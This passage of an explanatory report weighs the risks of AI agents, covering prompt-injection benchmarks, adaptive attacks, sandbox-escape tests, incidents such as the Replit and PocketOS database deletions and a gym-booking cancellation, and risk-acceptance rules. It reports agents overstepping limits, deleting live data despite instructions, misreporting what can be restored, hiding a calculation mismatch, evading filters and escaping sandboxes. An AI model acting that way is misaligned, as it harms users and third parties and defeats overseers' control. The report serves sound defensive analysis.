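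Later Claude models seem to be at least as resistant, except for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, reports that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 largely matched the top models against adaptive attackers in coding and screen-operating tests but did worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, again mostly when operating a screen. A vendor that moves its agent to a cheaper model may therefore change the firm's risk.

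In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported results on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rate within 15 attempts was 5.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the rate was 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, so a single attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

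The method doesn't seem to favour Anthropic's models, though the company has an obvious interest in that comparison. Gray Swan, which runs the benchmark, tested Claude without any special protection against prompt injection, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had such protection. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants attacked directly in the competitions behind the benchmark, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

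Opus 5's score more than doubled between the two versions, from 2.0% to 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It also had to run the new version with Anthropic's filters for dangerous topics switched on, and these filters sometimes hand a request to an older model. A score therefore applies only to one version of a test, so a July figure for one product isn't comparable with a September figure for another.

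### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the earlier attempts turned out. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.002, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998^15, or 3.0%, for 15 attempts. The measured figure was 2.0%. The formula's estimates were also too high for other models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder's report on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

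| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Rounding explains some of the gap. A published 0.2% could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula would then give 2.2% to 3.7%. But rounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol or the one in the last row, where success should be almost certain under the formula but attackers failed more than a third of the time.

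The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so attempts are not independent. Suppose there are 30 scenarios, one where each attempt succeeds 6% of the time and 29 where no attempt ever succeeds. The average per-attempt rate is 6% divided by 30, or 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.94^15) of having succeeded in the weak scenario and no chance in the others. Averaged over all 30 scenarios, that is 2.0%, the same as the measured figure. People outside Gray Swan can't tell from the averages whether Opus 5's weaknesses follow this pattern, but any unevenness of this kind makes the measured figure lower than the formula's.

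The formula therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker on average, but the average may not apply to a particular firm. In the imaginary example, a firm whose setup resembles the weak scenario faces a 60% chance of a breach after 15 attempts, and a firm that resembles any of the others faces none. A firm can't tell from a published 2.0% which group it belongs to without testing its own agent.

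Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims, and Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each email had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the sender could expect about one success. But the agents may run on the same model and read the same text, so their results are likely to be correlated. The sender would then usually get nothing and occasionally compromise many mailboxes at once.

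### Zero successes out of 129

For the July card, Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5, down from 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, they succeeded in none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited the zero as a sign that prompt injection might be solved, at least for browsers.

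A score of zero is compatible with a range of true success rates. Let *p* now be the true chance that attackers succeed in a scenario of this kind within ten attempts. The chance of seeing no success in *n* scenarios is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for *p* at the value that would give this result a 5% chance, so that (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

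When no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the estimated upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would produce zero successes less than one time in 20. The test is therefore good evidence against a rate of 10% but weak evidence against a rate of 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

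Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence about other scenarios, so it would be wrong to calculate the limit from all 1,290 attempts. Doing so would lower it to 0.23%, but would repeat the error that made the formula for repeated attempts go wrong.

With auto mode on, attackers succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios against the older Opus 4.8. The corresponding limit for one success in 129 is about 3.6%, and one success is statistically hardly distinguishable from zero. The results without safeguards are better evidence of progress, since attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5.

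However, more capable models are not always more resistant to attack. When the models had no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic regards as more capable overall than Opus 5, and in 0.93% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

The 2.3% limit is better than a claim that the agent is secure because it could be proved false, which is what Herley asks of a security claim. But it applies only to scenarios like those in the test. The rule of three assumes that testers drew their scenarios at random from the situations that matter, and nobody can draw at random from attacks that people have yet to invent.

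The true rate could be higher than the test suggests. In the September version of the browser test, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored zero in 110 scenarios, but Anthropic had reused attacks that red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed against the older Opus 4.7. Nobody in that test was working out how to defeat Opus 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack earlier models directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

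The rate could also be lower in practice. The red teamers were professionals, and Anthropic arranged the scenarios so the agent always encountered the attack. Most emails and web pages contain no attack, and many real attacks are probably cruder. An attack success rate is the chance of harm *given* an attack, so the firm's chance of harm also depends on how often someone attacks, which these tests don't measure.

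The score of zero is also specific to Anthropic's own product. The test ran inside Claude Cowork, an application that always has the probes switched on, so the accountancy firm couldn't assume the same result for a mail agent from another vendor, even one that ran on Opus 5.

### Attackers who adapt

The history of published defences is a good reason to distrust a low score from a fixed test. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, adjusted them based on how it responded, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original tests had measured performance against existing attacks, but a defence gives attackers a reason to develop new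 ones.

Anthropic cites this work as its reason for testing with adaptive attackers, and its own 2026 results show the same pattern. In the July coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had made Shade stronger by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

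Part of that jump came from the filters used in the September tests rather than from a stronger attacker. These filters look for dangerous requests about hacking, and when one reacts, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of the new one. With the original Shade and these filters on, the rate for Opus 5 was already 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, but every success came through the older model and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

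A safeguard against one danger had therefore allowed another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. The filter problem doesn't excuse Opus 5, because some of the attacks succeeded against the model itself. Fable 5.1's 2,826 clean answers are encouraging, but they come from at most 40 scenarios, and the filter had removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

The probes cut the stronger Shade's per-attempt success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. A safeguard like this slows down a determined attacker but doesn't keep him out. It is still useful, because at 12.80% an attacker needs about eight tries on average, if every try is equally likely to succeed, and each failed try gives somebody a chance to notice, as David C recommends.

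Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, and that seems right. The attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, and it had 200 attempts at each. A criminal writing to the accountancy firm doesn't know which model reads the mail, what instructions the firm gave it or whether an earlier attempt failed. The 91% therefore doesn't predict how often attacks on the firm would succeed, but it does show that the July figure of 0.56% depended on the limits of one attacker. A buyer can't know how far the next attacker will get.

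Tailored attacks also beat the assistant in nearly every scenario of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment. Designs that isolate outside text, such as CaMeL, are better protected because their guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Rewording the message won't help an adaptive attacker, who has to find an assumption that fails, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did with the hand-over between agents.

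A score of zero on one type of job also doesn't show that an agent is safe on another. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that all 200 attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

### Failures without an attacker

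An agent can score zero on every attack test and still do harm without being attacked. Tests for this kind of failure are newer and measure different things.

One kind of test gives the agent a task it can't finish honestly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the agent. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

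That is a large improvement within a few months, but it is harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is too good, and testers can't fully correct for that because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

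Training can encourage this behaviour by accident. Anthropic found that some of the exercises it used to train Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer had rewarded guessing passwords, and that the habit had carried over to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from later training. In its July card, Anthropic described an early version of Opus 5 that lost its login to a service during a test. The model tried common passwords and eventually got back in by another route that someone had left open. At the accountancy firm, an agent locked out of a supplier's website might do the same, and the supplier could take it for a break-in.

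An average such as the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 also doesn't show which kinds of task the failures involved. In this case there were more than 50 failed scenarios. If they all involved one kind of task, a firm could keep the agent away from it, but if they were scattered, someone would have to check all of the agent's work.

An attack success rate matters only when somebody attacks, but an agent can overstep its limits on any job. If Mythos 5.2 did so as often in ordinary work as in the test scenarios (3.1% of the time), and the jobs were independent, the chance of at least one instance in 100 jobs would be 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%. The rate in ordinary office work is almost certainly far lower, since most of the test scenarios had no solution except escaping the sandbox.

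Some failures are too subtle for a count of this kind. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case in which the model was asked a multiple-choice question about a company's net working capital (current assets minus current liabilities). It calculated $3,300, which was not among the options, so it guessed which option the examiner wanted, answered about $3,600, and left a figure out of its explanation that would have exposed the mismatch. An accountant who read the explanation without checking the sum might have missed the error. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. That rate is reassuring, but a single job can take many responses, and monitoring counts only the cases it detects.

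## What has gone wrong with agents in use

Tests measure what an agent does in situations that testers have built. Researchers depend largely on reported incidents to learn what happens when people give agents access to their own files and accounts. A few incidents are reported in enough detail to establish what the agent could reach, what it did, what the damage cost and which safeguard was missing or failed. Some of these involved an outside attacker, while in others the agent erred without an attack. The damage was often worse because someone had carelessly given the agent more access than the job needed or left an entry point open.

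### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Users message it through a chat service such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can read files, browse the web, send messages and run commands on their computers. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project, and it became very popular in early 2026.

OpenClaw's developers write in the documentation that there is no "perfectly secure" setup, and they advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. By default, however, OpenClaw starts with broad access. It runs commands without asking for approval, which the developers call "intentional UX" (user experience) for a program with one trusted owner, and it leaves its sandbox off.

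According to *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agent inherits the privileges of the account that installs it, so it can open any file its user can, including stored passwords and access keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can open those files too. If the user connects the agent to a shared chat channel, it may also obey anyone who posts there.

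The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes a specialist who applies the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is especially dangerous if it has access to private data, reads material from outsiders and can send messages out. OpenClaw meets all three conditions, and so would the accountancy firm's mail agent.

Attackers soon found that uploading malicious add-ons was easier than misleading the model. Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, many of them from ClawHub, a public marketplace where users upload their own. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. IMDA also cites Trend Micro, another security company, which found data-stealing Mac software disguised as YouTube downloaders and cryptocurrency trackers. The missing safeguard was vetting, which is hard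 to do well. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a study in which three scanners checked 67,453 submissions to ClawHub for dangerous skills. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that owners had left hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. Zheng and colleagues add that the panels leaked configuration files containing access keys. Anyone who takes over a panel can also hide or rewrite messages before the owner sees them, which makes the takeover hard to notice.

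By late April 2026, a public catalogue also listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in the program itself, over ten of them critical. The developers had released more than 100 updates by then, so an owner who installed them was exposed to fewer of these vulnerabilities.

IMDA advises people to keep the open-source version of OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, and off any computer that holds such data. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one all-powerful agent. It also recommends that software enforce human approval for irreversible actions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first. It says that granting OpenClaw broad powers should be "an intentional decision", so that users knowingly accept the risk instead of overlooking the default settings. The accountancy firm's mailbox is full of tax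 records, so following IMDA's advice on sensitive data would mean choosing a different product.

### A stranger on a waiting list

On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man it called Andrew had used OpenClaw to book gym classes. The agent reserved places months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age, the agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list. This moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't.

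The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about the case the next day. ASD attributes the behaviour to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when these may affect other companies' services or other users.

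Least privilege would not have prevented the cancellation. The agent used a booking system open to any member, and the system let it do something no member should be able to do. A check in the gym's software would have prevented the cancellation, and so would a rule that Andrew had to approve each change before the agent made it.

The loss was small, but the stranger who bore it had never agreed to any risk. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. It reports no criminal charges, and explains that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the change was unauthorised. Andrew was entitled to accept risks to his own bookings, but not to other people's.

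Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. ASD's notice doesn't independently confirm it, since it relies on ABC's report. But nothing in the account is technically surprising, and missing checks of this kind are a common flaw in web software.

Steinberger told Information Age that any similar program could have done the same, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models in Anthropic's July tests. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a newer model would do.

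### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory guide described a way to return a project, including its database, to an earlier state.

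The freeze failed because the agent could still change live data. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and building a planning-only mode. Separating the databases is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

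The second deletion, in April 2026, hit PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when a login problem stopped it. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. It happened even though Crane's team had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

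Some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. According to Information Age, Crane said that three months of reservations were gone, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, later restored the data from its own backups. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower keys existed, but he concedes that Railway's setup process made it easiest to create a broad one. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such delay when a program sent the command directly. Railway has since added the delay there too.

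The PocketOS agent could delete live data because someone had left a key in a file. Nobody at the company seems to have decided to give the agent that ability, so a list of the permissions the company had knowingly granted would not have shown the danger. The accountancy firm could have the same problem if its agent ran on an office computer with saved passwords.

Abdelwahab also writes that a newer Railway connection for agents has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This claim is too strong, because a fixed set rules out actions outside it but still lets an agent use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

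Both agents wrote confessions that the press quoted widely, but these are poor evidence of why the deletions happened. A model asked to explain itself writes whatever fits the conversation, and Replit's agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Agents have also caused harm during testing. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a controlled test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

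### Attack, error and careless configuration

| Case | What the agent could reach | Known cost | Missing or failed safeguard | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | All the user's files and stored keys | No count of victims | Vetting of add-ons | Outside attack |
| Exposed OpenClaw panels | The same | Leaked access keys | Keeping the panel off the public internet | Careless configuration |
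| Gym waiting list | A booking system open to members | A stranger's place in the queue | Check on who cancels, approval by the user | Unprompted error |
| Replit | A live database | Data deleted, then recovered by hand | Separation of test and live data | Unprompted error |
| PocketOS | A key to the whole hosting account | 30-hour outage, data later restored | Narrow key, delay before deletion | Unprompted error and careless configuration |

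The PocketOS agent's mistake did so much damage because the key it used wasn't limited to the test copy. With a limited key, the same wrong guess would have destroyed only some test data. An organisation can't stop a model from guessing wrongly, but it can control which keys the model can find.

Most of the well-documented cases are errors, but errors aren't necessarily more common than attacks. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and both Lemkin and Crane described theirs on social media. The victim of a malicious skill may learn only months later that someone has used a stolen password, and may never connect the theft to the agent.

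### Why cases give no rate

One case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. After PocketOS, no vendor can reasonably say that written rules will keep a coding agent away from live data. A case also shows the minimum for how bad a failure can be, since PocketOS would have lost far more if Railway had not kept its own backups. Cases also reveal assumptions nobody had thought to test, such as that a key in an unrelated file was harmless.

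Reported failures alone can't establish how often agents fail. The failure rate is *k* / (*s* × *N*), where *k* is the number of reported failures, *s* is the share of failures that people report, and *N* is the number of jobs that agents did in the same period. Suppose the press reports ten database deletions in a year. If agents did ten million database jobs and the press covered every deletion, the rate is one in a million. If they did 100,000 jobs and the press covered one deletion in ten, the rate is one in a thousand.

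Nobody knows *N* for agents, because people don't record uneventful uses. Waymo can divide the crashes of its driverless cars by the miles they have driven, but no one counts every use of the agents that people run on their own computers. The share *s* is also unknown. A firm that loses client records has good reasons to keep quiet, and it may be unable to reconstruct what happened. IMDA warns that OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a folder that the computer clears at every restart. When a failure happens inside a laboratory, the public depends on the company to report it honestly. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, makes this complaint about OpenAI in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*.

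Incident databases collect cases, but their entries can be secondhand or incomplete. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news article about PocketOS. The OECD's entry on the same event is a machine-written summary that lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention that data was recovered. These databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but a rising number of entries could reflect more failures, more agents or more press coverage.

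Dividing the 824 malicious skills by the 67,453 submissions in the scanner study gives a rate of 1.2% that means very little, because the two numbers come from different teams using different methods. The scanners also disagreed so much that even the count of dangerous skills is uncertain. A skill that only one scanner flags may be a threat that the others missed or a false alarm. The 1.2% would also be a share of skills, whereas a user's risk depends on how many people install each one.

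### Monitoring that counts every use

A company that runs its own agents can also count the uses in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models before release. According to its card for Opus 5, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), and did so to finish the user's task. In one instance, the model had clear instructions not to use a certain command to fetch web pages. It reasoned that the rule couldn't be meant to apply to the page it needed, fetched the page with that command and didn't tell the user.

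Anthropic gives the same 0.01% ceiling for Mythos 5.1 in its September card. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised in order to get past a broken permission check, and very rarely started other agents with their permission checks switched off.

Unlike a collection of cases, these figures can be used to estimate how often an agent will break a rule. If the accountancy firm's agent handles 100 emails a day and needs ten completions for each, then at the ceiling of one in 10,000 it would break a rule in this way about once every ten working days. Most of these events would probably be harmless. Anthropic gives no exact figure, so the true rate could be well below the ceiling.

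It could also be higher, because a monitor counts only the cases it detects. Unlike the firm's staff, Anthropic's know the models' weaknesses, and the monitored traffic includes some test runs. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, although it published unflattering examples along with the rate. Both cards give the rate only as "fewer than 0.01%", so a reader can't tell from them whether Mythos 5.1 broke rules more or less often than Opus 5.

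### Where tests and field evidence disagree

Mythos 5.1 has both a monitoring figure and a test score for similar behaviour. In the deliberately weakened sandbox that Help Net Security described, it used passwords or files from outside in 21% of scenarios, more than 2,000 times the monitoring ceiling of 0.01%. Part of the gap arises because the test counted scenarios and the monitor counted completions. If each scenario took 50 completions and each violation involved only one, the test rate would be 0.42% of completions, still 42 times the ceiling. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because few of the test tasks could be solved honestly. The monitor may also have missed cases that the test was built to catch.

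All 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in VentureBeat's coding example failed, but the same model, working as a coding agent, deleted PocketOS's database with no attacker involved.

Zheng and colleagues cite a test in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped, on average, only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. If attackers reached every user, most users would have suffered a breach by now, but nobody has reported losses on that scale. Perhaps few users meet a serious attack, or many breaches go unnoticed. The available evidence fits both explanations, which have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to install OpenClaw.

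Incidents can make tests more realistic. Anthropic's automated audit, in which one model probes another in about 3,200 simulated sessions, includes scenarios that continue real sessions where a model had behaved destructively. One published excerpt closely resembles the Replit case. Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, but it decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic warns that the audit's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. In the audit, Opus 5 took reckless actions much less often than Opus 4.8 but ignored explicit constraints about as often.

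## Working out whether the remaining risk is worth taking

The accountancy firm cannot look up its chance of harm in attack tests or incident reports. The partners still have to decide, and a rough calculation helps as long as they remember which figures are guesses. An agent is worth adopting if its benefit exceeds the expected residual loss plus the cost of the safeguards. The expected loss is the firm's exposure (likelihood times loss) added up over everything that could go wrong in a year.

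The partners should compare the agent's losses with those from their current way of working, not with zero. If an agent would cause $3,000 of damage a year and the staff now cause $2,500 through misfiled invoices and payments to fraudsters, adopting the agent adds only $500 a year. Milner told ITWeb that his customers enter the likelihood and impact of agent risks in their ordinary risk registers and weigh them against everything else that needs money and time. The comparison can also count against the agent, because a bookkeeper's slip usually sends one return to the wrong person, while a misled agent could send two hundred before anyone notices.

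### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and a real firm would have to use its own. The agent brings a benefit of $12,000 a year before subtracting its own expected loss. This is the value of the staff time it saves, plus the losses from misfiling and fraud that staff would no longer cause, minus its subscription and the cost of its safeguards.

Suppose attackers make two attempts a year on the mailbox and each has a 2% chance of success, so the firm can expect 0.04 successful attacks a year. A successful attack usually costs $50,000 in legal advice, letters to clients and lost business, but one in twenty costs $1 million because the attacker gets many clients' records at once. The average cost of a successful attack is 0.95 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $97,500, and the expected loss from attacks is 0.04 × $97,500, or $3,900 a year. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong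 deadline in a reply, cost another $500 a year. The total expected loss is $4,400 a year, which leaves a net gain of $7,600.

The partners can use the same calculation to find how much higher the success rate could be than they estimated before the agent loses them money. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, attacks cost 2 × *p* × $97,500 a year. The gain disappears when that cost reaches $11,500, at a success rate of about 5.9%. The partners may be able to judge whether the rate is below 5.9% even though they can't know that it is 2%.

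They could also remove the agent's ability to send, so that it drafts replies for a person to send. Suppose this halves the agent's benefit and the cost of its errors, and makes successful attacks a tenth as frequent, which cuts attack losses by 90%.

| Per year | Agent sends replies | Agent only drafts them |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Ordinary errors | $500 | $250 |
| Expected attack losses | $3,900 | $390 |
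| Net gain | $7,600 | $5,360 |
| Chance of a $1 million loss | 0.2% | 0.02% |

On average the restriction costs the firm $2,240 a year.

### How wrong the inputs can be

The drafting agent earns less, but its result depends much less on guesses. It stays worthwhile until the success rate reaches about 29%, and it becomes a better choice than the sending agent above about 3.3%. Partners who can choose between the two versions should therefore ask whether the success rate is below 3.3%, which is harder to establish than whether it is below 5.9%. Testing can barely establish this, since even zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%. The number of attempts matters just as much. At a 2% success rate, six attempts a year instead of two would eliminate the sending agent's gain.

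The cost of a breach is no easier to estimate. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley describes a survey that put the cost of identity theft in 2004 at $47 billion. He and a colleague examined how such surveys reach their totals and concluded that the figures could not be trusted to within a factor of 100. A firm that takes its $50,000 estimate from a published average may be using a figure with a similar error.

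An estimate of a probability can look balanced and still be much too optimistic, because a higher true rate can add far more to the expected loss than a lower one can remove. Suppose the partners say "about 2%" but would be equally unsurprised by a rate ten times lower (0.2%) or ten times higher (20%). If those two rates are equally likely, their average is 10.1%. At that rate the sending agent loses about $8,200 a year, while the drafting agent still gains about $3,800.

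### When an average misleads

Expected value is the right guide for someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, explain this with two investments, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first either gains $200,000 or loses $100,000, and the second gains either $40,000 or $60,000. Both average $50,000, so a risk-neutral investor has no preference between them. A risk-averse investor prefers the second and would accept a lower average for its steadier return.

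A $1 million loss could close a ten-person firm. If a thousand such firms adopted the sending agent, together they would gain $7.6 million a year, and about two would suffer the million-dollar loss each year. That is worthwhile for the group, but a firm that closes has no later gains to make up for its loss. Each firm's 0.2% yearly chance of that loss also adds up to about 2% over ten years.

One common way to quantify risk aversion is to value wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's money is as bad as doubling it is good. The partners can then work out what guaranteed yearly payment they would value as much as the agent with its risks. Assuming at most one successful attack a year, a firm worth $1 million would value the sending agent at about $550 a year and the drafting agent at about $4,500. A firm worth $5 million would value the sending agent at about $7,400 and the drafting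 agent at about $5,300. Two firms could therefore agree on every estimate in the table and reasonably choose different agents.

The $550 figure is very sensitive to the firm's wealth, because a logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If the firm were worth slightly less than $1 million, the loss would exceed its wealth, and the method would reject the sending agent however large the benefit. Few people avoid ruin that strictly, since most accept a tiny chance of death to drive to work. The calculation is still useful because it shows how quickly a modest average gain shrinks when one outcome would take nearly everything.

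Some losses are irreversible, and money may not make up for them. Railway could restore PocketOS's database, but nobody can make a tax return private again once a stranger has read it. Whether a choice can be undone therefore deserves some weight in addition to the average outcomes. A firm that starts by letting an agent draft messages can let it send them later, and even waiting has some value if the firm will learn something in the meantime.

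### Rules for accepting a risk

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected gain, provided that gain is positive. It uses all the estimates, including those of the benefit, and it suits small, frequent losses such as misfiled invoices, because these average out. Under this rule the firm would choose the sending agent. The objections are that it treats frequent small losses the same as a rare catastrophe with the same expected loss, and that it leaves out who gets the benefit and who bears the loss.

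Another rule is a fixed limit. The partners might decide that no tool may carry more than a 0.1% yearly chance of a loss that would close the firm. The sending agent, at 0.2%, would fail, and the drafting agent would pass. A limit is easy to state and check, but the choice of 0.1% over 0.3% is largely arbitrary, and the rule doesn't account for benefits, however large. It also gives nobody a reason to reduce a risk already below the limit, even if the remedy is free. Ten tools that each carry a 0.09% risk would all pass, though together they would carry nearly 0.9%.

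British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, people must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Taking away the agent's power to send costs the firm $6,000 of benefit and saves $3,760 in expected losses. The cost is 1.6 times the saving, which is too high under the expected-value rule but not grossly disproportionate, so under the British rule the firm should restrict the agent. Hiring someone for $30,000 a year to remove the last $390 of attack losses would be grossly disproportionate. Unlike a fixed limit, the British rule pushes people to keep reducing risk, but they can disagree about what "grossly" means. It can also permit a high risk merely because reducing it would be expensive.

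The strictest rule is to refuse whenever the worst case is intolerable, however unlikely it is. The NCSC follows this rule when it advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. If the partners applied the rule to everything, the firm could not have a mailbox, since an employee could also send every client's return to a stranger. The rule works better when they apply it to particular abilities. They can let the agent file invoices but not send mail or change bank details, without estimating any probabilities.

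It is sensible for a small firm to rule out any option with too high a chance of ruin before comparing average gains among the rest. That favours the drafting agent, at a cost of $2,240 a year. A larger firm with the same estimates might find that none of the options threatens its survival, and could compare average gains straight away.

### How much to spend on protection

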